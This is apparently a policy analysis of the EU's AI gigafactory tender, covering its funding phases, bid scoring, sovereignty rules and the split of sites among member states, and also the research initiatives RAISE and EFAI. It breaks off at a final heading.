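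The Commission described the €20 billion as an investment fund in which EU money would absorb some of the other investors' risk. Companies showed so much interest in an informal first round that the number of sites later rose to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

Regulation 2026/150, which the Council adopted in January 2026, allowed EuroHPC to support a gigafactory either by paying part of the cost of its computing equipment or by promising to buy an equivalent amount of computing time, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. Before the tender, EuroHPC told governments that it planned to let each bidder choose. Money for equipment would arrive at the start, while payments for computing time would be spread over five years. Either way, public authorities would receive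 a share of the site's computing.

When EuroHPC opened the call on 30 July 2026, it offered only the purchase. Taxpayers therefore pay nothing for a site that never opens, but bidders must finance all the construction themselves, which makes the public money less useful to them.

Suppose the EU buys €200 million of computing time in five equal instalments, one at the end of each year of service. To a company whose capital costs 10% a year, they are worth about €152 million on opening day. Under the earlier guidance, EuroHPC would have raised the total to about €264 million to make up for the delay. The ceilings in the final tender apply to the purchases themselves, so the bidder bears the cost of the delay.

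### Two sizes of site

EuroHPC JU wants four medium-sized gigafactories (Lot 1) and three large ones (Lot 2). Each would open with some of its chips in phase 1 and expand in phase 2.

| Per site | Medium (Lot 1) | Large (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in phase 1, H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after phase 2, H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing after phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
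| EU money in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money in phase 2, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

A consortium can spread its gigafactory over several sites, even in different countries, if one of them eventually reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents. It can build as large a site as it likes, but the EU will not pay more than the amounts in the table.

The minimum sizes are smaller than they look. The Commission originally planned for about 100,000 of the latest chips, but the tender calls for the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022. A medium site could open with 48 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, which hold 72 chips each. That would give it barely more computing power than JUPITER.

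The power requirement is more generous. EuroHPC expects a large site to need 20 to 50 megawatts for its first 40,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 100,000 would need 50 to 125 megawatts, so a site with 150 megawatts would have room for more chips. Grid connections take years to arrange in much of Europe, so this spare capacity might be worth more than the chips.

### Phases and payments

EuroHPC originally wanted bids by 12 November 2026. It moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), and then gave bidders for the medium sites until February. The lack of bids in October proves little, because companies usually submit bids for large tenders just before the deadline.

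EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Each winner signs a framework contract, which sets the general terms, and a first purchase contract for phase 1. It then has at most 18 months to build the site, install the chips and pass a technical audit. If the winner for a large site signed in mid-2027, it would have to open the site by the end of 2028. The EU and the states would then pay for computing time for five years.

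Phase 2 begins only if the EU's next long-term budget funds it, and EuroHPC cannot award any of that money before 2028. The EU must also set up a successor to EuroHPC and approve the spending. Once it has done so and signed a further contract, the consortium has 12 months to expand the site. The framework contract lasts only six and a half years, including construction, so each delay to phase 2 leaves the consortium less time to earn public money from the new chips.

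EuroHPC will reject any bid that lacks a binding plan to reach the full size, but the EU is committing itself only to phase 1. If the money for phase 2 never comes, the EU could end up with seven sites totalling about 220,000 H100-equivalents, little more than a third of the 600,000 it hopes for.

EuroHPC has already fixed how it will set prices in phase 2. It starts with the phase 1 price per H100-equivalent and adjusts 80% of it for inflation and for the market price of renting AI chips. The other 20% never changes:

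**new price = old price × (0.8 × inflation × change in rental prices + 0.2)**

If the rental price of a given amount of computing power halves while other prices rise by 5%, the public buyers' new price is 0.8 × 1.05 × 0.5 + 0.2, or 62% of the old one. They would pay much less than before, but more than the market as a whole.

Bidders must offer fixed prices for the phase 1 chips for the entire contract. This gives them a predictable income, which is the purpose of having the public as an early customer. But chips lose value as faster ones appear, so by the fifth year the public may well be paying more than the market price.

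### What the public buys

EuroHPC is not buying bare chips. It divides the services it wants into three layers:

| Layer | What users get | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct access to the chips, with storage and software for scheduling jobs | Expert teams that bring their own software |
| 2 | Ready-made tools for building, training and adapting models | Scientists and AI developers |
| 3 | Finished models and AI services, with safety and auditing tools | Public administrations and small companies |

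At first, half of the public's hours at a medium site, and 40% at a large one, will be for layer 3 services. The rest will be for layer 2, which includes layer 1. EuroHPC can shift the mix by up to 10% in the first contract and more freely later.

Much of the initial public money will therefore pay for using finished models. The operator chooses which open or commercial models to offer. In a worked example, EuroHPC prices a layer 2 hour at €2.50 and a layer 3 hour at €3.50. At those prices, with equal hours in each layer, 58% of the public money at a medium site would go to layer 3. This may be a sensible way to spread AI through town halls and small firms, but it doesn't help anyone train a model.

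A team that wants to train one would mostly need layer 1, for which the public pays the layer 2 price. The operator only has to make its best efforts to provide the chips in one block for a very large training run.

EuroHPC buys the EU's share of the computing hours, and each state decides who uses its own share. A start-up might therefore have to apply separately to EuroHPC and to its own government. Nobody has yet said that EuroHPC or any state will reserve a large part of its share for a single developer.

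### Where the money comes from

The EU's spending on a site can equal at most 17% of the site's IT CAPEX, the cost of its computing equipment. This includes chips, storage, networking, racks, cooling for the machines and the initial software, but not land, buildings or running costs. National governments must at least match the EU's money, so if the EU spends the full 17% and they match it exactly, the two together could buy computing time worth 34% of the site's IT CAPEX.

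A large site would need about €1.18 billion of equipment (€200 million ÷ 0.17) to receive the full €200 million from the EU in phase 1. A medium site would need about €590 million of equipment to receive its full €100 million.

Sites of the minimum size would probably cost much less. At the 2024 prices that Juijn and colleagues used for GB200 superchips and their connections, equipment costs about €13,500 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the first 40,000 H100-equivalents at a large site would cost €540 million, and the EU could spend only about €92 million there. The site would need about 87,000 H100-equivalents to receive the full €200 million.

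The gap is wider after phase 2. Seven sites of the minimum size would have about €8 billion of equipment, which would limit EU spending to about €1.4 billion. To spend the €5 billion it has provisionally planned, the EU would need sites with more than €29 billion of equipment. Storage, cooling and software would add to the €8 billion, and chip prices may have changed since 2024, but even if the equipment cost twice as much, the EU's maximum would be €2.8 billion.

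The most likely explanation is that EuroHPC kept a budget for 100,000 new chips per large site and then set the minimum size in H100s. €29 billion spread over 600,000 units is about €49,000 each, close to the cost of a single B200 with its connections, which is €46,000 based on Juijn and colleagues' figures. The EU will not be able to spend all the money it has planned unless bidders build far more than the minimum.

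The figure usually given for the programme is €30 billion, as in Stan (2026), *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. A third of that is public money, which arrives only as the sites deliver computing time, so the consortia must first raise the full cost of construction from shareholders and lenders. EuroHPC mentions the European Investment Bank and an InvestAI Facility as possible sources of help.

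The public would get an estimated 14% of a site's time over five years. On the estimate above, purchases worth 34% of the equipment come to about €4,600 per H100-equivalent over that period. The budget that Juijn and colleagues drew up implies a cost of roughly €0.75 per H100-equivalent per hour, before staff and profit. At that price, €4,600 buys about 6,100 of the 43,800 hours in five years. The share could be lower, because managed services cost more than bare chips. The operator would have to find other customers for at least five-sixths of the site.

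Some potential bidders doubt that they can find enough work for a gigafactory. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, has set conditions for taking part because he expects the tender to leave a site with too little work, according to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*. His company is doubling the number of chips at its sold-out AI site in Munich. There is evidently demand for a site of that size, but a gigafactory has to fill several times as much capacity.

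### How EuroHPC scores the bids

A consortium's members need a combined average turnover of at least €200 million a year. The consortium must also have built and run a data centre of at least 5 megawatts in the past three years. That is a low requirement for a company that wants to run a 150-megawatt data centre, so evaluators have to use the scoring to identify the experienced bidders.

Evaluators first give each bid marks out of 100 for technical quality, financial feasibility and impact on Europe. A bid that scores below 60 on any of them is eliminated. The quality score, X1, is the weighted average of the three marks, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% respectively.

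The second score, X2, gives up to 50 points for the number of chips and up to 50 for the services. A large site gets 10 points for chips if it meets only the two minimums, and all 50 if it has 70,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 200,000 after phase 2. The third, X3, is for price. The cheapest bid gets 100 points, and one that costs twice as much gets 50. The final score is:

**0.5 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 + 0.25 × X3**

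This gives each part of a bid the following weight:

| Part of the bid | Share of the final score |
|---|---|
| Price of public computing time | 25% |
| Technical quality | 20% |
| Financial feasibility | 20% |
| Number of chips | 12.5% |
| Range and quality of services | 12.5% |
| Impact, including EU sovereignty | 10% |

An imaginary large site, for example, scores 80 for technical quality, 75 for finance and 70 for impact, so its X1 is 76. Its plan for 55,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 150,000 after phase 2 earns 30 points, and its services earn 40, so its X2 is 70. It charges €1.00 per H100-equivalent per hour and the cheapest rival charges €0.80, so its X3 is 80. Its final score is 38 + 17.5 + 20, or 75.5.

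The consortium could gain 2.5 points by planning for 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 150,000, at a cost of perhaps €675 million. Cutting its price to €0.89 would gain the same 2.5 points and cost far less, because the discount would apply only to the public's small share of the site. The formula therefore gives bidders a much stronger reason to offer cheap public hours than to build a very large site.

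Both X2 and X3 depend on how EuroHPC converts chips into H100-equivalents. For each number format, it combines a chip's arithmetic speed, C, with the speed its memory could support, M:

**performance = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/C)**

For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, C is 989 trillion operations per second and M is about 838 trillion, so the result is about 454 trillion. The 4-bit formats raise the average for newer chips. Based on NVIDIA's published speeds, a B200 would count as about 2.3 H100s without those formats, compared with 3.2 in EuroHPC's list. A bidder that chooses chips for their score will tend to favour those that are good at running models over those that are best at training them.

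Independent technical and financial experts advise on the bids' scores, and EuroHPC's executive director can suggest changes to the ranking. The governing board makes the final choice. Good bids that are not selected go on a reserve list for a year, in case more funding becomes available.

### Sovereignty rules and the exemption for large customers

EuroHPC considers a gigafactory sovereign if Europeans control it and foreign governments cannot interfere with it. Each consortium needs a lead company, the coordinator, that is established in the EU and controlled by EU entities or citizens. The site must be in the EU, and the coordinator or the local host must run the essential systems there with its own qualified staff. Operating data must stay in the EU under the law of a member state.

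These rules are partly a response to laws such as the American CLOUD Act, under which US authorities can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. A public body will also oversee each site, and major changes of ownership will need its approval. EuroHPC may end the contract if a company from an ineligible country takes control. This is better protection against foreign takeovers than Finland had when AMD bought Silo AI.

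Foreign companies can still join a consortium. The list of eligible countries includes the United States, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. EuroHPC justifies this by arguing that the EU market may not offer everything a gigafactory needs.

Bidders must also plan to have cloud and AI software under European control running no later than the fourth year after opening. The public pays for only five years, so it might use the European software for little more than the final year. The criterion covering European technology and strategic autonomy is worth 6% of the final score, less than a quarter of the weight of price.

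The biggest exception is for anchor customers, which commit early to a large purchase and so help a site raise private finance. They can include American cloud companies. An anchor customer that rents half a gigafactory, for example, can run that half in its own way and sell services from it to its own customers, and those services may fall outside the sovereignty rules. The site must still screen the final users, and the public oversight body must approve any foreign access that raises security concerns.

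Open Future, a digital policy think tank, argues that the customers big enough to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to include the companies the EU wants to depend on less. Data centre operators in Europe already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because such contracts repay the investment faster. Open Future also objects that the EU is betting on one kind of AI, because building very large sites before there is European demand for them steers developers towards models that need such sites.

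The European AI Forum, an umbrella group of AI associations including Germany's KI Bundesverband, had asked for stricter rules five months before the call. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), it asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which foreign cloud giants had a dominant position and to reserve computing time for European users, with priority for start-ups, small companies and researchers.

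The associations got roughly half of what they asked for. A foreign company can't lead a consortium, and spreading the public payments over five years, another of their requests, makes them easier for national budgets to bear. But only the hours the public buys are reserved for public purposes, and the operator can sell the rest to customers worldwide.

EuroHPC JU argues that a guaranteed public customer lowers the risk enough to attract private investors. It expects large cloud companies to help sites open quickly and cover their costs, and it requires each bidder to have a timetable for bringing in more European customers. Some exemption of this kind was probably unavoidable, given how little of each site the public sector will buy. The timetable is the weak part, because a cloud company will want a contract that lasts for most of the chips' useful life. European customers may therefore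 have to wait until the chips are old.

At least one bid does not depend on an American partner. Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three smaller firms are bidding together for a Nordic-Baltic site, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). Like other bidders, they will need to buy their chips from an outside supplier.

### American chips

All 11 products on EuroHPC's list of chips come from NVIDIA, AMD or Google. Bidders may propose European chips for phase 2 if they think any are good enough, but they don't have to. Stan pointed out when the call opened that the hardware will remain American.

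The sovereignty rules can't do much about this, because they cover who runs the chips, not who makes them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but a future US administration could introduce a similar one.

EuroHPC asks bidders for letters of intent from chip suppliers and a plan for dealing with export controls. It gives the security of the whole supply chain 8 of the 100 technical points, or 1.6% of the final score. If the United States stopped selling chips to Europe, those already installed would keep working, although repairs and software updates could become difficult. Phase 2 would be affected much more, since most of the planned computing power depends on chips that nobody has ordered yet.

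## How sites and money are divided among member states

Governments that pay into a joint European project usually want some of the money spent at home. Geographic return is the expectation that a state will get contracts, sites or jobs in proportion to what it pays in. The European Space Agency (ESA) has a formal rule that it tries to keep each country's share of contracts close to its share of contributions, so a country that pays 10% of the budget can expect its companies to win about 10% of the work. Airbus's partners divided up the work of building its aircraft for similar reasons. If a member state has won few contracts from CERN, CERN gives that state's companies a chance to match the lowest bid.

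Governments keep expecting a local return because the main product of a joint project is often available to countries that paid nothing. Anyone can use a published discovery or an open AI model, but a data centre stays in one country, and its ministers can show parliament what the money bought. Without a local benefit, each government would be tempted to let the others pay. The disadvantage is that the best supplier or site may be passed over because of the country it is in. Draghi's report recommended gradually abolishing ESA's geographic-return rule.

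### How the tender ties money to territory

The gigafactory tender's funding rules have much the same effect as national quotas, although the tender sets none. Each government pledges its matching money for a site on its own territory. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a presentation to bidders in June, calls these "location-specific pledges". EuroHPC JU had already told governments that a state without a financial commitment could not take part in the joint purchase. Even an excellent consortium therefore can't win a gigafactory in a country that has not budgeted for one.

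The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists 18 signatories of the joint procurement agreement, including most of the large member states and all three Baltic countries. The nine member states that had not signed were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia.

A winning host gets more than ESA's rule would give it. In the first phase, the government of a country with a large site would spend €200 million on computing time there, and the EU would spend up to €200 million there too, mostly from taxpayers in other countries. The host would also attract private investment, since EuroHPC JU expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. A country without a site still pays towards the EU's share. Its researchers and companies can apply for the EU's computing hours, but it gets none of the construction work or local tax revenue.

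Governments can cover part of the matching money with EU funds. EuroHPC JU offered them guidance on using the pandemic recovery fund and the cohesion funds, which support poorer regions. This makes a site more affordable for countries such as Portugal and Greece. However, the call opened more than five months after the earliest date EuroHPC JU had planned, which left less time to use the recovery fund before it closes at the end of 2026.

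EuroHPC also told governments to stay out of the selection. They may not discuss future bids with individual consortia or reserve their pledges for bids with sites in only one country. If a government chose who received its money, EU law might treat the payment as its own subsidy to that company, which would normally need the Commission's approval. But public bodies can invest in a consortium, so a government can still be closely involved in a bid it is not supposed to favour.

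### Bids with several sites

A consortium can build several sites in one country, but the EU buys computing time only at the largest, so regions can't divide the EU's money among themselves. Countries can divide it through a cross-border bid, which may include one site in each member state, because the EU can buy time at all of those sites. One site must eventually reach 75,000 H100-equivalents, and the others can be smaller. In the tender's example, a bid has 75,000 in one country and 50,000 in another, which together are enough for a large gigafactory.

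A smaller site must have a very fast fibre connection to the main one and support it, for example by providing backup or taking over some of its work. EuroHPC calls such a site an antenna, a name it also uses for the support centres attached to AI factories.

If only one site is full-size, the EU's money is divided by the number of chips:

**site's share of EU money = chips at the site ÷ chips at all the sites**

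In the tender's example, a large gigafactory opens with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 comparable chips in another. The first site gets four-fifths of the EU's €200 million, or €160 million, and the second gets the remaining €40 million. If two or more sites are full-size, they get equal shares.

Each government only has to support the site on its own territory, which makes cross-border bids attractive to small countries. Suppose a consortium opens with 40,000 chips in one country and 5,000 in each of three others. The EU would spend about €145 million at the main site and €18 million at each smaller one. A small country could therefore take part by pledging about €18 million, less than a tenth of what it would need to host a large gigafactory alone.

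Under the two methods of division, a small change in a site's size can greatly change its share of the EU's money. A site with 74,000 H100-equivalents, paired with one of 150,000, would get 33%. With another 1,000, it would count as full-size and get 50%. The extra chips would cost about €13.5 million at the 2024 prices that Juijn and colleagues used. If the EU were spending €500 million on the project, the smaller site's country would gain about €85 million and the other country would lose the same amount. The consortium would receive no more EU money overall, but its two host governments could easily disagree over where to put the last few racks.

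Evaluators can give a cross-border bid extra credit for helping more national or regional groups of AI researchers and companies. The credit is small because it comes under impact on Europe, which makes up 10% of the final score. A bid that raised its impact mark from 70 to 90 out of 100 would gain two points overall. It might lose some of that advantage in the score for size, because chips at the smaller sites don't count towards it.

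EuroHPC adds together the capacity of full-size sites. Two sites in different countries with 100,000 H100-equivalents each score as well for final size as one site with 200,000. The scoring therefore rewards a large total but not putting the chips in one place, although a developer training a large model would much prefer a single site.

### The contest for sites

The Commission asked companies for expressions of interest in 2025 and received 76 proposals from 16 countries, at a time when it planned four or five sites, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The Commission reported that the respondents expected to buy at least three million of the latest AI chips in total. Four sites with 100,000 chips each would have needed 400,000.

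These figures are weak evidence of how many companies would invest. The submissions were not binding, and the Commission kept the respondents' names secret, so a company risked neither money nor embarrassment by proposing something far too large. But 16 governments learned from the submissions that somebody might build in their country. The Commission later raised the number of sites to seven, and EuroHPC JU now expects them to be in "at least seven Member States".

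Planned investment also rose, from €20 billion to €30 billion, so the average per site fell only from about €5 billion to €4.3 billion. On paper, the EU made room for more countries mainly by enlarging the programme.

Few bidders have announced themselves. The best-known candidates are these:

| Country or group | Location | Main participants |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Móra la Nova, Catalonia | The state technology investor SETT, Telefónica, the builder ACS, Santander, Multiverse Computing and the Catalan government |
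| Portugal | Sines, on the Atlantic coast | Led by the state development bank, Banco Português de Fomento |
| Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden | Oulu, Iru, Valmiera and a Swedish site not yet chosen | Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda |
| Germany | Bavaria, if it goes ahead | Deutsche Telekom and partners |

The Spanish and Portuguese bids show how hard it is to keep governments out of the competition, which in practice is largely between countries. Two public bodies belong to the Spanish group (Economía Digital, *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA*, 2026), and the Catalan government is providing more than 132,000 square metres of land (Segre, *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA*, 2026). Spain's minister for digital transformation, Óscar López, told journalists in August that he was "absolutely convinced" the bid would succeed (Europa Press,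 *López confía en que España acoja una de las tres primeras gigafactorías*, 2026). A rival Spanish consortium could legally have asked for the same national money, but it would have been competing against one its own government clearly wanted to win.

Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Sines has undersea cables, a deep-water port and plenty of power, but the head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were worried about bureaucracy.

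Spain and Portugal had not agreed on a gigafactory by late October. Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) put their commitment to the first phase at €200 million. This is probably the amount for each country, since it is also the figure for Portugal alone. A host needs that much to match the EU's full contribution to a large site.

The EU's spending limit applies to each project, which gives the two governments a good reason to bid separately. The EU could spend €200 million in each country if both won a large gigafactory separately, but would spend €100 million in each if they won jointly with two full-size sites. A joint bid would bring each country more EU money on average only if it more than doubled that country's chance of winning. It would also halve what each government had to pay, which may matter more to a finance ministry.

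Spain has promised another €50 million for the second phase, which would secure €50 million of the €800 million the EU could offer a large site. Governments can raise their pledges later, and few would want to promise hundreds of millions before the EU has agreed on its own budget. France has committed €100 million, according to press reports, enough to match the EU's first payment for a medium-sized site.

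Stan reported that the northern group plans to run its sites as one gigafactory, with Nokia supplying the network between them. All four host countries have signed the procurement agreement. The cross-border rules were written for bids like this, though one of the four sites still has to reach full size.

Germany, by contrast, has money and customers but no firm decision. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, said in November that he had expected public orders to fill 30–35% of a gigafactory, but that they would now fill at most 10–15% (Bernhard), in line with the official estimate of 14%. He said his investors could not finance the site on those terms. A bid requires a government pledge, but the pledge does not make the site profitable.

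### Why medium-sized sites got more time

On 5 November, EuroHPC JU gave bidders for medium-sized gigafactories until 4 February 2027, so that states could finish their budgets. It left the deadline for large sites at 3 December.

The deadlines are probably separate because of how governments make their pledges. Under EuroHPC's June plan, each state chooses either the medium or the large category. Its pledge can be provisional when the call opens but must be final six weeks before bids are due. With bids due on 3 December, pledges had to be final by 22 October, when many parliaments were still debating the next year's budget. The new deadline for medium sites moves that date to 24 December, by which time most of those parliaments will have voted.

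EuroHPC did not explain why the extension excluded the large sites. The most likely reason is that the states competing for them had already secured their money, as Spain and Portugal apparently had. Including the large sites would have delayed those states' projects to help governments that were not competing with them.

Because of the change, EuroHPC discarded every draft and completed bid in its system, including those for large sites, and everyone had to submit again through new links. The deadline for large sites passed on 3 December, and by 5 December EuroHPC had not announced who had bid. In June it had allowed about seven weeks for evaluation. If it keeps to that, it will rank the large sites in late January and the medium ones in late March.

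The delay does little harm to the programme as a whole, because EuroHPC has until the end of 2027 to commit the first phase's money. But it may be awkward for losing bidders. If each state funds only one category, a consortium that fails to win a large site can't simply enter a smaller version in the same country.

### Seven sites or one

The strongest argument for spreading the gigafactories is political. The Spanish parliament is very unlikely to vote €200 million for computing time in Bavaria. A single site would probably have to rely on its host government and the EU's limited budget. Seven sites also give more governments a reason to support the programme in the negotiations over the next EU budget.

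Electricity is another reason to have several sites, though not necessarily seven. At full size, the seven sites together must have at least 930 megawatts for computing, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Few places in Europe could connect that much new demand quickly. Höttges told reporters that land and power were not holding back a Bavarian gigafactory, which he thought could grow to hundreds of megawatts.

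The argument about access for smaller states is weaker. A researcher in Malta can use a computer in Finland over the internet, and the EU can reserve hours for users from any country. Hosting gives a small state construction work, some technical jobs and perhaps a local group of skilled users. These benefits are modest because a data centre employs few people for its cost.

Spreading the chips across sites does the most harm to the training of very large models. The smallest permitted large site has 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the seven sites together must open with 220,000. A training run that took nine months on the smaller number would take about seven weeks on the larger, if the chips worked equally efficiently. Spreading the chips hardly affects the everyday use of finished models.

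Fibre between the sites can't make them work as one machine. Oulu and Valmiera are about 830 kilometres apart, so a signal takes at least four milliseconds to travel between them, thousands of times longer than between neighbouring racks. Developers can reduce the effect of this delay by making distant groups of chips exchange results less often, and Google has trained models across several data centres. But this takes a very fast network and engineers who know how to use it. The tender's requirement for 75,000 H100-equivalents in one place sensibly guards against a gigafactory that is mainly a collection of smaller, scattered sites.

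Competition between governments can also waste money. If one offers free land and its neighbour responds with a tax break, taxpayers pay more for a site that somebody would have built anyway. EuroHPC has limited this for computing purchases. If governments pledge more than the EU contributes, EuroHPC cuts their payments to match the EU's, unless they want extra computing time and follow the rules on state aid. The limit doesn't cover every incentive a region can offer, such as faster planning permission or a better grid connection. Seven operators will also each have to hire a team and prepare European software for their site, although they could share much of that work.

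A better compromise would have been two or three much larger sites, each with small antennas in neighbouring countries. The cross-border rules already allow this, and small states could join for a few tens of millions of euros each. But the EU would spend no more on a cross-border project than on a large site in one country, so the partners would have to split the same money among more governments. Raising the EU funding limit for cross-border bids that put most of their chips in one place would give Spain and Portugal, for example, a much better reason to agree.

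## The joint European AI research bodies launched since 2025

Since 2025 the Commission and several governments have started two AI research bodies. RAISE connects existing laboratories and helps scientists use AI. EFAI is planned as a separate laboratory, and its founders intend to give it access to public supercomputers for five years. The gigafactories will have chips to rent out but no research programme of their own.

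### RAISE, an institute without a building

The Commission launched RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) at a summit in Copenhagen in November 2025. It is a "virtual institute", meaning its scientists stay at their own universities. RAISE offers them grants, contacts and help finding data and computing time. It is the closest thing so far to the AI Research Council that von der Leyen promised in 2024.

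RAISE helps chemists, doctors and other scientists use AI in their own fields and funds research on AI itself. According to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*, the Commission wants it to promote scientific and socially useful applications, not only commercial ones.

Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle : l’Europe lance RAISE pour ne pas décrocher en science* (2026) puts RAISE's starting budget at €107 million, to be followed by more than €3 billion a year by 2028. The second figure is the Commission's target for Horizon Europe's total annual spending on AI, not RAISE's budget, as the version of the announcement published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, shows.

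The Commission has divided the initial funding among several schemes. EACCNY lists €75 million for doctoral networks and "networks of excellence", groups of laboratories that research a subject together. ERA Portal Austria (2025) mentions another €3 million for a project to bring together scientists who work with AI.

In November 2026 the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI) won the competition to run a pilot of the virtual institute, Nauka w Polsce reported in *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). ELAI grew partly out of ELLIS, the network that began with the 2018 open letter. The University of Copenhagen leads its 33 partners, and another 21 institutions support it. By one ranking of computer science departments, the partners include eight of Europe's ten best AI research centres, among them Oxford, Cambridge and the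 Swiss institutes in Zurich and Lausanne. The partners will start work on 1 January 2027 on subjects that include making AI more efficient, safe and secure.

The Commission is giving ELAI €17 million over five years. Divided equally, that is about €100,000 a year for each partner, roughly the cost of one researcher. In 2018 the ELLIS signatories wanted up to €30 million a year for a single lab. ELAI's partners already have staff and buildings, so a small grant can still pay for exchanges and joint projects, though not for training large models.

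At a second summit, in Dublin in October 2026, the Commission asked companies and foundations for in-kind contributions to RAISE, such as access to AI models, computing capacity or data. Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to pledge, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Each donor must show sustained support that goes beyond its direct commercial interests. This is hard to judge, because giving scientists free use of a model also helps a company win future customers. At the same time, RAISE opened a hub where researchers can look for people, data and computing power in one place, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026).

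Among the advocates of a single laboratory, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argued in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that scientists' difficulty in adopting AI was a symptom of Europe's lack of trustworthy AI of its own. RAISE does little to address that lack. A biologist who uses a donated Google model may work faster, but she depends on Google as much as before. The laboratory CFG proposed would also cost about 300 times as much as RAISE's starting budget.

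A network of universities is a sensible choice for the narrower job of getting scientists to use AI, and it does not need its own frontier model. The Commission plans to expand RAISE under the next EU budget, so its growth depends on the same negotiations as the second phase of the gigafactories.

### From the Frontier AI Initiative to EFAI

In late 2025, France, Germany and the Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative. The Centre for Future Generations expected it to be the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world and to start in the first quarter of 2026.

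Halfway through that quarter, the planners had yet to decide on the laboratory's funding, location and leadership, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. They wanted a non-profit that would attract top researchers, do work too early for companies, and let its staff leave to found start-ups. Its first subjects could include reinforcement learning, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), AI for robots and other machines, and world models.

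An expert forum followed in April, but the launch came in December, eight months late. By then Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland had joined France and Germany, and the name had changed to the European Future AI Initiative.

EFAI is almost certainly the same project as "European Frontier AI". It has the same initials, non-profit form and three original backers, and it is also meant to keep talent in Europe and produce start-ups. The name may have been changed from "frontier" to "future" to avoid comparison with OpenAI from the first day.

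SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, presented a separate German plan with a similar name in Copenhagen in December 2025. The plan aims to build three new frontier AI laboratories in Europe, according to Next Frontier AI (2026). If both plans go ahead, they will compete for some of the same researchers.

### Who pays for EFAI

The Élysée gave three figures at the launch, and they measure different things:

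| Promise | Five-year total | Average per year | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | More than €1 billion | More than €200 million, if it lasts five years | Companies and probably public bodies |
| Private commitment | €800 million | €160 million | Founding partners, including Schwarz Digits and AMD |
| Computing time | 500 million GPU-hours | 100 million GPU-hours | The participating countries |

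The €800 million is probably part of the €1 billion, which would leave a little over €200 million from other sources. The founders seem to have left the computing time out of the total. They could have advertised a much larger sum if they had included it, since 500 million GPU-hours would cost $750 million to $1.5 billion at the $1.50 to $3.00 per hour that Denain and Wu assumed.

Companies have promised most of the money for EFAI, and the seven countries are mainly contributing time on machines already bought or ordered with public money. Some early coverage misreported this, including Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, which described the countries as pooling more than €1 billion.

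Schwarz Digits is the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. AMD supplied the chips for the LUMI supercomputer and will supply those for France's Alice Recoque. Most AI developers write their software for NVIDIA's chips, so AMD would gain a lot if a few hundred good researchers published code that runs well on AMD's. Europe would gain a second supplier, although AMD, like NVIDIA, is American.

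Because EFAI should get its computing free, it could spend most of its money on people. Its €160 million a year would pay for 320 employees at the average of €500,000 each that CFG budgeted. That is enough for a serious research laboratory, although Google DeepMind employs thousands. If part of AMD's contribution comes as chips or engineers' time, the laboratory will have less to spend on salaries.

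The computing time has only been planned so far. At 100 million GPU-hours, it would be nearly the EU's entire annual share of JUPITER and about 12 times the one-year prize that EUROPA won. With that much, EFAI could plan several years of experiments.

How much computing the hours provide depends on the machines. If they are all on JUPITER, they equal about 100 million H100 hours a year, compared with about 31 million on the older chips in Italy's Leonardo. OpenEuroLLM's engineers also found that hours spread across several machines are less useful than the same number on one.

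Other scientists could lose computing time to EFAI. JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo are all in countries that founded EFAI, and together they have about 50,000 AI chips. Running nonstop, these could provide 438 million GPU-hours a year, but up to half of that belongs to the EU. If EFAI's time came entirely from the other half, it would use nearly 50% of that half. Some of LUMI's time also belongs to countries outside the group. New machines such as Alice Recoque will ease the pressure, and so would a contribution from the EU's share. The Commission has promised to speed up the approval of matching resources for EFAI, which could include hours from that share.

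### Who will control it

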